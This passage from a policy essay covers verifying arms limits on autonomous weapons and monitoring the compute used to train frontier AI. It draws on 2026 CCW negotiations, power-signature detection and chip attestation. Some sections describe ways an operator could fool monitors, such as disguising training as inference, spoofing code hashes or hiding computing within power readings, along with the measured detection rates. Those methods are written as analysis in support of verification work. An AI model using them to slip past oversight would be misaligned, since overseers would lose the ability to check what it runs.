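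A verified cap would probably reduce the pressure on China to build more missiles, though perhaps not by much. In the example, B would no longer need 290 extra warheads to guard against an improvement in A's software that it couldn't see. But China has other reasons for its expansion, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race* notes that Beijing won't discuss limits on its arsenal until the United States and Russia reduce theirs. Russia has so many warheads that a cap would matter less to its ability to retaliate. The 1972 treaty is also a discouraging precedent. Both arsenals kept growing for years after it, even if it made later cuts easier to agree on.

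A cap on interceptors also does not limit the first strike. If AI helped A find B's mobile launchers, so that only 25 warheads survived instead of 50, 20 interceptors that never missed would leave 5. B would want more launchers even if inspectors could prove that A had kept to the cap.

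## Autonomous weapons: showing that a human is in control

Rules on autonomous weapons can't ignore software as easily as a cap on interceptors can. The cap works without covering software because no software can make up for a missing interceptor. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Most governments say they want human control, meaning that a person makes specified decisions about force. They disagree about which decisions those are, and a rival can't easily tell whether a person or a machine is making them.

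### Two drones that differ only in code

Suppose an army has two drones with the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead. A program on each drone classifies a vehicle in the camera's picture as an enemy tank. The first drone then sends the picture to an operator and waits for permission to attack, while the second attacks without waiting. The two programs may differ by a single instruction, which no satellite or visiting inspector could see from outside.

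One drone can also attack with or without human approval. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so engineers may let the drone finish an attack alone if it loses contact. At a peacetime demonstration, with a clear signal, an operator would approve every shot. In a war with heavy jamming, the same drone with the same software might seldom get approval before firing. Battlefield evidence may not establish whether a human was in control either. According to Anews, public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

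### Defences that have to fire quickly

Short-range defences against missiles and drones are the hardest case for human control, because they may have to fire before a person can decide. Suppose a sea-skimming missile flying at 700 metres a second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship. It will hit in about 36 seconds. The radar takes 5 seconds to confirm the track. The ship's interceptors fly as fast as the missile, and the crew wants to stop the missile at least 5 kilometres away.

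| The crew's plan | Latest moment to fire the first interceptor | Time left for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | 21 seconds after detection | about 16 seconds |
| One shot, and a second if it misses | 7 seconds after detection | about 2 seconds |

A trained officer facing one missile may be able to approve a shot in sixteen seconds but not in two, and several missiles at once would leave less time for each. Drones are slower but can arrive in larger numbers. If thirty will reach a base in one minute, an operator who needs five seconds for each will have approved only twelve shots by then. The American navy's Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, has an automatic mode because human approval can be too slow.

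A rule that a person must approve every shot would therefore cripple these defences, and few navies would accept it. Exempting defensive weapons would also be a problem, because some of them could be used to attack. A gun bolted to a ship can do little except protect the ship, but an interceptor drone is a small armed aircraft that could be reprogrammed to attack a truck.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. The rule would allow both a gun that fires at incoming missiles and a drone that finds and attacks tanks, so it would protect civilians better than it would reassure a rival that fears an attack.

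People could also make the decision earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people write directives before an autonomous system deploys, so that someone remains responsible for what it does. A directive for a ship's gun might specify the hours of operation, the area, and the speed and height of the targets. American policy is compatible with this. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

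An order given in advance may not be legally enough. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so a commander can't fully discharge it when switching the weapon on. An agreement would also have to limit how long an advance directive lasts and how large an area it covers before anyone could check compliance, because an order covering one ship for an hour and an order covering a whole front for six months are both advance directives.

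### Looking for AI inside the weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for a Georgetown University research centre, asks two narrow questions: does a weapon contain AI, and what can that AI command? Other specialists had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, since a forbidden program could hide in any part they missed. Mittelsteadt replies that a drone is a collection of subsystems, and that inspectors can concentrate on the ones that release the weapon. His method would work like this:

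1. The two states agree on "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. On an armed drone, these include the subsystem that releases the weapon.
2. Everything else, such as the operating system and fuel management, is a "quarantine zone". Inspectors can't look inside it, so they assume that it contains AI.
3. All instructions to the weapon go through a checkpoint, which is a simple program that accepts commands only from approved sources.
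4. Inspectors read the checkpoint's code and trace where an order to fire can come from. If it can come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection.

A checkpoint can also allow some instructions from a program and block others. For example, it could let a secret navigation program send coordinates to the weapon but block any order to fire. The method is attractive because a person can tell what a short checkpoint program will do by reading it, which nobody can do with a neural network.

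This method leaves two large gaps. First, the checkpoint can confirm that an order to fire came from the control station with the right electronic key, but not that a person sent it. Inspectors would have to examine the control station too, and a state could connect a computer there after they left. Second, even if nobody cheated, the method would show only that a person was in the chain of command, not that the person was exercising judgment. If AI chooses the targets and a tired operator approves each one in a second, the drone still passes.

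Mittelsteadt concedes that current weapons are not built this way and that separating their subsystems would take years. He also proposes a cruder inspection for AI chips alone, and three ways to detect changes after inspectors leave.

| Check | What it can prove | What it exposes | What a software update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification zones and checkpoints | Secret software on the drone can't order the weapon to fire | The weapon-release code, which could help a hacker | Can remove the checkpoint as soon as inspectors leave |
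| Search for AI chips | A subsystem has no specialised AI hardware | The layout of the electronics | Can add AI that runs on an ordinary processor |
| Hash of the code | The code is the same as at the last inspection | How often the code changes | Changes the hash, even if the update is harmless |
| Scrambled copy of the code | The same, by direct comparison | A working copy that a rival can test for weaknesses | Makes the inspectors' copy out of date |
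| Sensor for the processor's radio emissions | The processor is behaving as it did when inspectors calibrated the sensor | When the drone is running, and possibly fragments of code | Sets off an alarm, even if the update is harmless |

The search for AI chips works best on large, expensive aircraft, which need fast processing. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone, the type armies are buying in the largest numbers. An AI chip might also be used only to steady the camera. He recommends the search only as a first step.

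A hash of the code is a better test. Mittelsteadt illustrates how hashing works with the Book of Genesis, which is reduced to a string of 64 characters. A small change to the text would produce a completely different string. He suggests fitting a weapon with a device that periodically hashes its software and broadcasts the result. He is right that it is extremely unlikely that anyone could alter the code without changing the hash. But the weapon belongs to the state under inspection, which could more easily cheat by programming it to run new software while still reporting the old hash. Attestation is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would then have to trust the chip that signs the record.

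Legitimate updates also make inspection harder. If an army has 20 types of drone and updates each one monthly, inspectors will see 240 changed hashes a year, almost all for harmless reasons. It would make more sense to hash only the checkpoint, which should rarely change, and let the army update the rest freely.

The radio method relies on the faint signals that processors give off as they work. A sensor learns the normal pattern and reports departures from it. In research funded by the Pentagon, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also change the signals. If a sensor wrongly raised an alarm in one test in a thousand, daily tests of 1,000 drones would produce about one false accusation a day. Any device that broadcasts from a drone in wartime would also reveal the drone's position, so these checks are more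 practical in a hangar than in combat.

### A record of each attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, start from what the weapon did. In 2013 they proposed that states keep tamper-evident records of each engagement and release them only if someone challenges one. The following example uses invented details:

1. At 14:02:11 a drone's camera picks out a truck. A recorder saves the picture, the drone's position and the time.
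2. At 14:02:14 the picture appears on the operator's screen. A recorder at the control station saves what the operator sees.
3. At 14:02:32 the operator approves the attack with a personal electronic key, and the drone fires two seconds later. The recorders save the signed approval and the time of firing.
4. That evening a computer adds a long random number to the file and calculates its hash, which begins 9c41. The state sends the hash to an international body, which notes the date. The random number prevents anyone from discovering the contents by hashing guesses until one matches.
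5. Ten months later another government alleges that the drone attacked the truck on its own. The international body demands the file, and its inspectors calculate the hash again.
6. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the evening of the attack. The inspectors can see that the operator had 18 seconds to study the picture and approved the attack before the drone fired.

If the operator had actually approved the attack at 14:02:40, six seconds too late, and an official had later changed the recorded time to 14:02:32, the record's new hash would be completely different from the original.

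The matching hash proves that the state settled on its account that evening, not that the account is true. A control station could generate approvals automatically, with no human operator, and store them in a consistent file. The state would have to do this for every attack, before it knew which ones a rival would challenge or what videos and wreckage might turn up. That is riskier than altering the records afterwards, but a determined government could do it.

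It could also not record an attack. The accuser would then have to show that the attack happened and whose drone carried it out, which is difficult when both armies build drones from the same commercial parts.

The records expose very little until someone challenges them. The number of hashes would reveal the number of attacks, but a state could avoid that by sending one hash a day for all its files together. Answering a challenge would reveal more, because the file shows how good the camera is and how the operators work. A government at war would probably refuse to release the file until the fighting was over.

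Software updates undermine this method much less than they undermine inspections, because a file about an attack in March remains valid even if the drone's software changes in April. However, the recorder has to be a separate device that the drone's software can't alter.

This is also the most promising check for short-range defences, because it adds no delay. A human doesn't approve each shot when a gun is in automatic mode, but the gun's file could contain the order that switched it on, the limits in that order, and the speed and path of each target. Inspectors could then check whether the gun had stayed within those limits.

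The records are better suited to enforcing the laws of war than to reassuring a rival before a war starts. In peacetime a force makes few attacks or none, so there is little to record. A state that feared a surprise attack by thousands of autonomous drones would learn nothing from the records.

### Limits that outsiders can see

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider intrusive inspections a weak option as long as a state can update its software after the inspectors leave. Continuous monitoring might solve that, but they warn that an army that improved its software just before a conflict could trigger an alarm, and its rivals might mistake a routine update for a violation.

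They suggest building the permitted code into hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite. This would complement Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones with the checkpoint stored on such a memory chip, and replacing each chip takes a technician an hour. Ten technicians would need two and a half working weeks to convert the fleet, whereas a software update might take an evening. Surprise inspections of a few drones would then have some chance of catching a breakout under way.

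Governments could also limit weapons based on features an observer can see, regardless of the software the weapons run. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with a human operator. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it exposes | What a software update does |
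|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of all the software | What the weapon was running that day | Potentially everything about how it works | Makes the result out of date |
| Permitted code on a permanent chip | The weapon can't use a different checkpoint | The design of the chip | Nothing, until someone replaces the chip |
| Ban on all small armed drones | A state isn't openly fielding them | Where its forces store and train with drones | Nothing |
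| Rules for how unmanned ships behave near others | How a ship behaved in encounters that others saw | Very little | Can change the behaviour before the next encounter |
| Vienna Document visits to AI-enabled equipment | Declared equipment exists where the state says it is | The numbers and readiness of the units visited | Can add AI to a vehicle without changing the count |

A ban on small armed drones would probably be the hardest of these to get. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and small drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. A state could also break out of the ban quickly, because soldiers can turn a commercial drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. A limit on larger armed drones, which are fewer and need runways or launchers, looks more realistic.

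The last row refers to a proposal to extend the Vienna Document, the European agreement on military visits and data exchange, to equipment that uses AI. The document already requires states to show one another new types of major weapons after deploying them. States could add AI-enabled systems to their yearly declarations and demonstrate them to visitors. This would be cheap and familiar, but the host would choose what visitors see, and governments would have to agree on when a software update makes an old vehicle count as a new type. China doesn't belong to the agreement, and Russia no longer supplies data under it.

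### Is software too easy to change?

Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig, who edited a 2022 book on AI and arms control, doubt that traditional verification can carry over to AI. Inspectors have usually counted objects, but a state can copy or change software in seconds.

Mittelsteadt replies that verification doesn't have to be perfect. He quotes the arms negotiator Paul Nitze's test of whether a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Ten altered drones would not be significant. This is a good answer for missiles, because a cheating state has to build them one at a time, which gives inspectors a chance to find the early ones. It is weaker for software, because a state that can secretly alter ten drones can usually alter ten thousand the same night.

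The doubts therefore seem right about any promise that depends on software alone. They are less convincing about promises that tie the software to something slower to change, such as a permanent chip or a limited number of launchers, or about records of past attacks. These measures cover less than most supporters of human control want, but a state could check them.

### The text of September 2026

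The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on autonomous weapons on the night of 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says the text is non-binding but marks a significant step after more than a decade of talks.

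The report contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which earlier talks had failed to produce. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to weapons and components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a UN transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that selects its own targets within a class, but not one used against a particular group of targets, such as one formation, that the attackers picked themselves.

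On that reading, a ship's gun in automatic mode would seem to count, because the crew chooses the class of target and the machine chooses which missile to shoot at. So would the drone that attacks on its own only when it loses contact with its operator. A definition based on capability closes a loophole but makes checking harder, because records of past attacks can't show what else a weapon could do. Finding that out requires examining the weapon itself.

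The text appears to give states no way to check one another. The chair's summary, in the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists the description, the existing laws of war, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. France mentioned "verification measures", in the interpreter's English, but may have meant the reviews in which each government checks the legality of its own weapons. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, a limit that would rule out most of Mittelsteadt's inspections.

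Late changes to the draft removed some of what verification would need. In July it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that all four terms disappeared, along with references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Traceability was the closest the draft came to requiring Gubrud and Altmann's records. The loss of design and development matters too. If the rules cover only use, a state breaks none of them until it fires a weapon, so inspectors who visit a barracks need a rule about what the state may build.

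In the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed a paragraph covering manufacturing because its use of "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work. According to an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, the final report does little more than restate existing law.

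### What the governments want

A week after adopting the report, states explained their positions at a preparatory meeting.

Russia argued that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". Leaving that choice to each state is a bigger obstacle to verification than Russia's opposition to a treaty, because each government could define human control in a way its own weapons already meet, and inspectors would have no common standard to apply.

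The United States praised the new description and the passages on human judgment, and wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. It has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. At the September meeting it proposed voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons, and called this a confidence-building and transparency measure. The exchanges might be useful, especially for officials who would otherwise guess at a rival's rules. But they would impose no limits, and a state could describe its best practices and leave out the rest.

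In a statement of only a few sentences, China supported developing rules under the convention and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that Beijing has long held that such weapons must remain under meaningful human control, which sounds stricter than the American position. But in a 2022 working paper, China defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly, with criteria that include killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Hardly any army would want such weapons, so China's offer to ban them is little evidence of what it would give up.

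Many other states want a treaty. By September, 76 had called for negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Panama doubted that it was worth keeping a group that repeated the debates of the past ten years. But India wanted the discussions to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology.

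### The mandate of 21 November

Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that when the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

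The new mandate goes further than the old one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The experts now have to develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

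Supporters of a treaty have a way around the consensus rule. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, explains that under Article 8 of the convention a majority of members, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference. The 70 members that favour negotiations would be enough if they all agreed to use this route, which is not certain.

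A treaty made this way could set a standard, help discourage exports and make some weapons harder to justify in public. But it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out. It would then do little to reduce the fear that leads these rivals to automate their forces, because neither would have promised the other anything an inspector could check.

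## Monitoring the computing power used to train advanced AI

Inspectors would struggle to tell what a drone's software does, but they could find and count the computers that produce the most advanced AI models. Developers make such a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The largest training runs keep thousands of specialised chips busy for months, in buildings that satellites can see. Governments have therefore taken an interest in "compute", the amount of calculation a training run uses. For a time the United States required reports on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

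Rules of this kind depend on developers reporting honestly, because no technical method for verifying a training run exists yet, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Rivals would want more than self-reporting. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, works through what a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China would need.

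### An agreement to give warning

Daley's agreement would not limit how much either country could train. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations, and would accept monitoring of that run. Either could still build whatever it liked, but it couldn't surprise the other. The agreement would work roughly like this:

1. National law obliges AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
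2. Before a run above the threshold begins, the country declares it.
3. A technical secretariat, which both governments control, receives a narrow set of records about chip use.
4. The secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and with evidence from other monitoring.
5. If they don't match, it asks for managed access, meaning a visit on terms that protect unrelated secrets.
6. If it finds a serious breach, the governments apply penalties they agreed on beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

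The comparison in step 4 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A run at the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 34 million of them, 2 million are unaccounted for. At that rate, the centre would need almost three years to complete a secret run of that size, but ten centres with the same gap could finish one together in three and a half months.

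Broken chips or bad bookkeeping might also explain the missing hours. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, warns that cheaters will blame malfunctions if inspectors readily accept that excuse, and that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. It recommends first testing the equipment to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of error or malice. Uppsala University (2026) similarly concludes from the history of arms control that monitoring should run continuously and that inspectors should visit when it shows something odd.

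The process also has to be fast. If the secretariat received records once a month, took two weeks to analyse them and needed another month to arrange a visit, inspectors could arrive ten weeks after a secret run began, when a three-month run would be nearly over. Daley points out that detecting a run after the laboratory has finished and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning.

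### How inspectors could check

Two surveys cover most of the proposed methods: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, an American think tank. The RAND survey describes six "layers", each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself.

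| Method | What it would show | Readiness according to Scher and Thiergart | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site holds | Possible at once, with access to the site | Not one of the six layers |
| Attestation by chips | Where a chip is, or what it has run | Probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with | Has unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
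| Devices that watch a chip or its network | What data the chips exchange or hold | One design could be ready to add to existing chips in under two years | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Hard to rely on against a state that is hiding something | Could fit existing data centres, but has unsolved technical problems |
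| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the declared work really took place | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust, "a tall order" | Probably needs the same |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Likely to be effective | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | The same | No estimate in the summary | Has precedents and may need no cooperation, but effectiveness is unclear |

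For attestation, a chip would sign its records with a secret key that never leaves it, and the secretariat would use a matching public key to check the signature. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. If an answer reaches a server within two thousandths of a second of its signal, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. Both checks depend on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign false records or answer from somewhere else.

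Inspectors can audit a training run by re-running part of it. The laboratory saves its model at regular points during training. Inspectors pick one stretch at random, repeat the calculation on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. This can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the surveys combine re-running with power meters or network taps.

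A secret data centre is the most difficult case, because it would contain none of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips, while a training run might be split among several smaller sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The agreement would also need to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves open whether large numbers of consumer graphics cards could serve the same purpose.

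The surveys differ on how soon governments could verify an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement very soon if they had to, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. The vast majority of the methods need years of research, but physical inspections and other access could often take their place. Baker and colleagues put more weight on the unfinished technology. They think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could give some assurance early on, but they expect a determined state to get around the chip features and external devices until the technology is much further along. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but this is only modestly reassuring because nobody had built most of the devices or tried to defeat them.

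### The tests of 2026

Researchers have since tested some of these ideas, mostly by measuring power use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip made for AI data centres. They recorded 930 five-second samples during training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished the three with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

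The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. Software prepared for other disguises still caught three of these at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, rising to at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. That last figure is weak evidence of how well the software would catch a disguise that inspectors haven't thought of. But the disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

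Gargiulo and Kulp compare this with an earlier test that used the chip's own measurements. That test reached 98.2% on average but only 42.6% against the hardest disguise. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads those measurements and could make it report false ones.

Inspectors could monitor a large data centre more easily with a meter on its power cable than with a sensor on every chip. During training, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run.

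A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a single site, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The researchers therefore also tested the software on whole days of recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day. At that rate, an inspectorate watching 100 sites would get one false alarm about every ten days, which seems manageable. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the software still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs when it judged a whole day.

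That disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments, the operator needed 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model. If the same held at full scale, a secret run of 100 days would take between 193 and 367 days on the same chips, giving the other side much longer to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that no published study had measured false alarms for this method. The new figures partly fill that gap, but they come from simulated data centres, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

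Power consumption is a much worse guide to how much computing took place. A data centre that could do 100 units of work in a month might declare 60. If inspectors know that each declared unit uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, they have to accept any reading up to 84. An operator that does the declared work as efficiently as possible uses only 60 units of energy and has 24 left. If hidden work needs 0.8 units of energy per unit, that is enough for 30 units of it. If inspectors could re-run some of the declared work and establish that it used between 1.0 and 1.05 units of energy per unit, the operator could hide less than 4 units of work.

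In their study of hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues made this calculation with measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If a centre could perform 10²⁷ operations over the life of the agreement, the worst case would leave room for more than eleven secret training runs at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The tightest restrictions would leave room for a little over half a run, so two such centres could still complete one between them.

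*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a network tap that would hash all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the traffic behind any of them for examination in a secure facility. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would find at least one false record 96% of the time. The device wouldn't stop a secret training run, but it should make it hard to get the finished model out through the monitored cables. It is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

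Checking AI calculations by re-running them has also become more precise. Two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly, so cheating can be mistaken for normal variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to reproduce inference exactly, with little loss of speed, so that a check gives a clear pass or fail.

A pilot tested attestation on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot report used Nvidia's measurements to put the extra computing at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. The auditors could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. An auditor working with a cooperative company can accept these limits, but China and the United States would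 probably not accept them from each other's companies.

### Fear of spying and demands for proof

A rival could learn something else from almost any record that helps the secretariat. Daily totals of chip use might show when a laboratory starts its experiments and how often they fail. Outages would show how reliable a country's data centres are. Vaynman's warning about what AI could extract from an inspection applies to these records too. Daley adds that a rival could store them until it had better AI, so a government deciding what to hand over has to guess what future systems could infer from them.

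He thinks this could start a feedback loop:

1. A government that fears spying restricts the records it will share.
2. The other government becomes less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the standard requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains how the loop begins, and Daley adds the domestic politics, which he takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists realised that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was feasible, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the construction work and the other traces the test would leave. Both sides could cite sound science, but opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for a cheating state,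 while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be.

People could have the same argument about chip-hours. In the earlier example, supporters could say that the missing 2 million chip-hours were less than 3% of a threshold run, while opponents could say that ten such sites would be enough for a complete run within four months. Both would be right, and better meters wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

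The loop is avoidable because some methods can provide more evidence of compliance without exposing more information. The neutron test for Soviet missiles let American inspectors check many canisters while opening very few. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system has collected, kept and passed on.

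In the network tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues, the cable carrying hashes to the inspectors passes through a simple optical splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator can then check that only hashes are leaving over that cable without having to trust the inspectors' equipment.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) takes another approach, in which an AI auditor examines secret files inside a protected part of a computer and answers a limited number of questions about them. By the paper's calculation, an inspector could extract at most about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. That is far too little to steal a model, although 1,000 sessions would add up to 10 kilobytes. But some valuable secrets, such as the location of a hidden military site, would fit into 80 bits.

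Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. The study supports the idea that designers can test for leaks instead of asking governments to trust the inspectors. But Daley acknowledges that results from six separate tasks don't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, which would also have its own spies and satellites.

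Filtering can also delay warnings. If the secretariat published one answer every three months, saying only whether the records were consistent with the declarations, it would reveal very little about a laboratory's schedule, but a three-month training run could be over before the answer came. Weekly answers would give earlier warning, but they would also show roughly when something changed.

Daley expects filterability to slow the loop but not end it. He recommends that specialists from both countries test equipment together before their governments adopt fixed positions, and that any new demand for access be based on test results. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. AI monitoring would need much shorter rounds of testing, or the equipment would be out of date before anyone agreed to use it.

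### Why would the leader sign?

Daley assumes that both sides would rather have warning than a chance to get ahead in secret. This assumption is reasonable if a lead lasts only a few months, but much less so if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system could keep its advantage for good.

Suppose that a country loses 50 points when a rival's advance surprises it, because it has to catch up in an emergency. If one country achieves lasting dominance, it gains 1,000 points and its rival loses 1,000. Warning prevents both the surprise and the dominance. Country A then compares what it would gain from receiving warnings with what it would lose by giving them.

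| A's chance of making the next big advance first | A gains from signing if it thinks the chance that a secret advance brings lasting dominance is |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | anything at all |
| 60% | below 10% |
| 80% | below about 1.7% |
| 90% | below about 0.6% |

The exact limits depend on the invented values. If being surprised meant a loss of 500 instead of 50, a country with an 80% chance of being first would sign as long as it put the chance of lasting dominance below about 17%. But the pattern holds for any such values. The country that is behind always gains from signing, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. A clear leader gains only if it doubts that its lead would last.

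A country that leads in AI also has alternatives to an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States may not need one if it can keep its lead by controlling exports of AI chips and protecting its models from theft. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from AI's potential to increase a state's power significantly and reach the conclusion in their title, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance's worry in 2025 that China might not stop if the United States paused. Daley's agreement avoids that problem because it doesn't require anyone to pause, but it would still let China see when to speed up.

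The leading country might still sign if it were less sure of its position than it seemed. A government that suspects a large secret project abroad will think its own lead is smaller, and it has more to gain from monitoring.

The leading state might also accept monitoring because it fears attack. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance. A leader that believed this threat might want to show that it was making no such bid. But Daley's monitoring would reveal a large training run without revealing what the leader meant to do with the model, and it might even help saboteurs decide when to strike.

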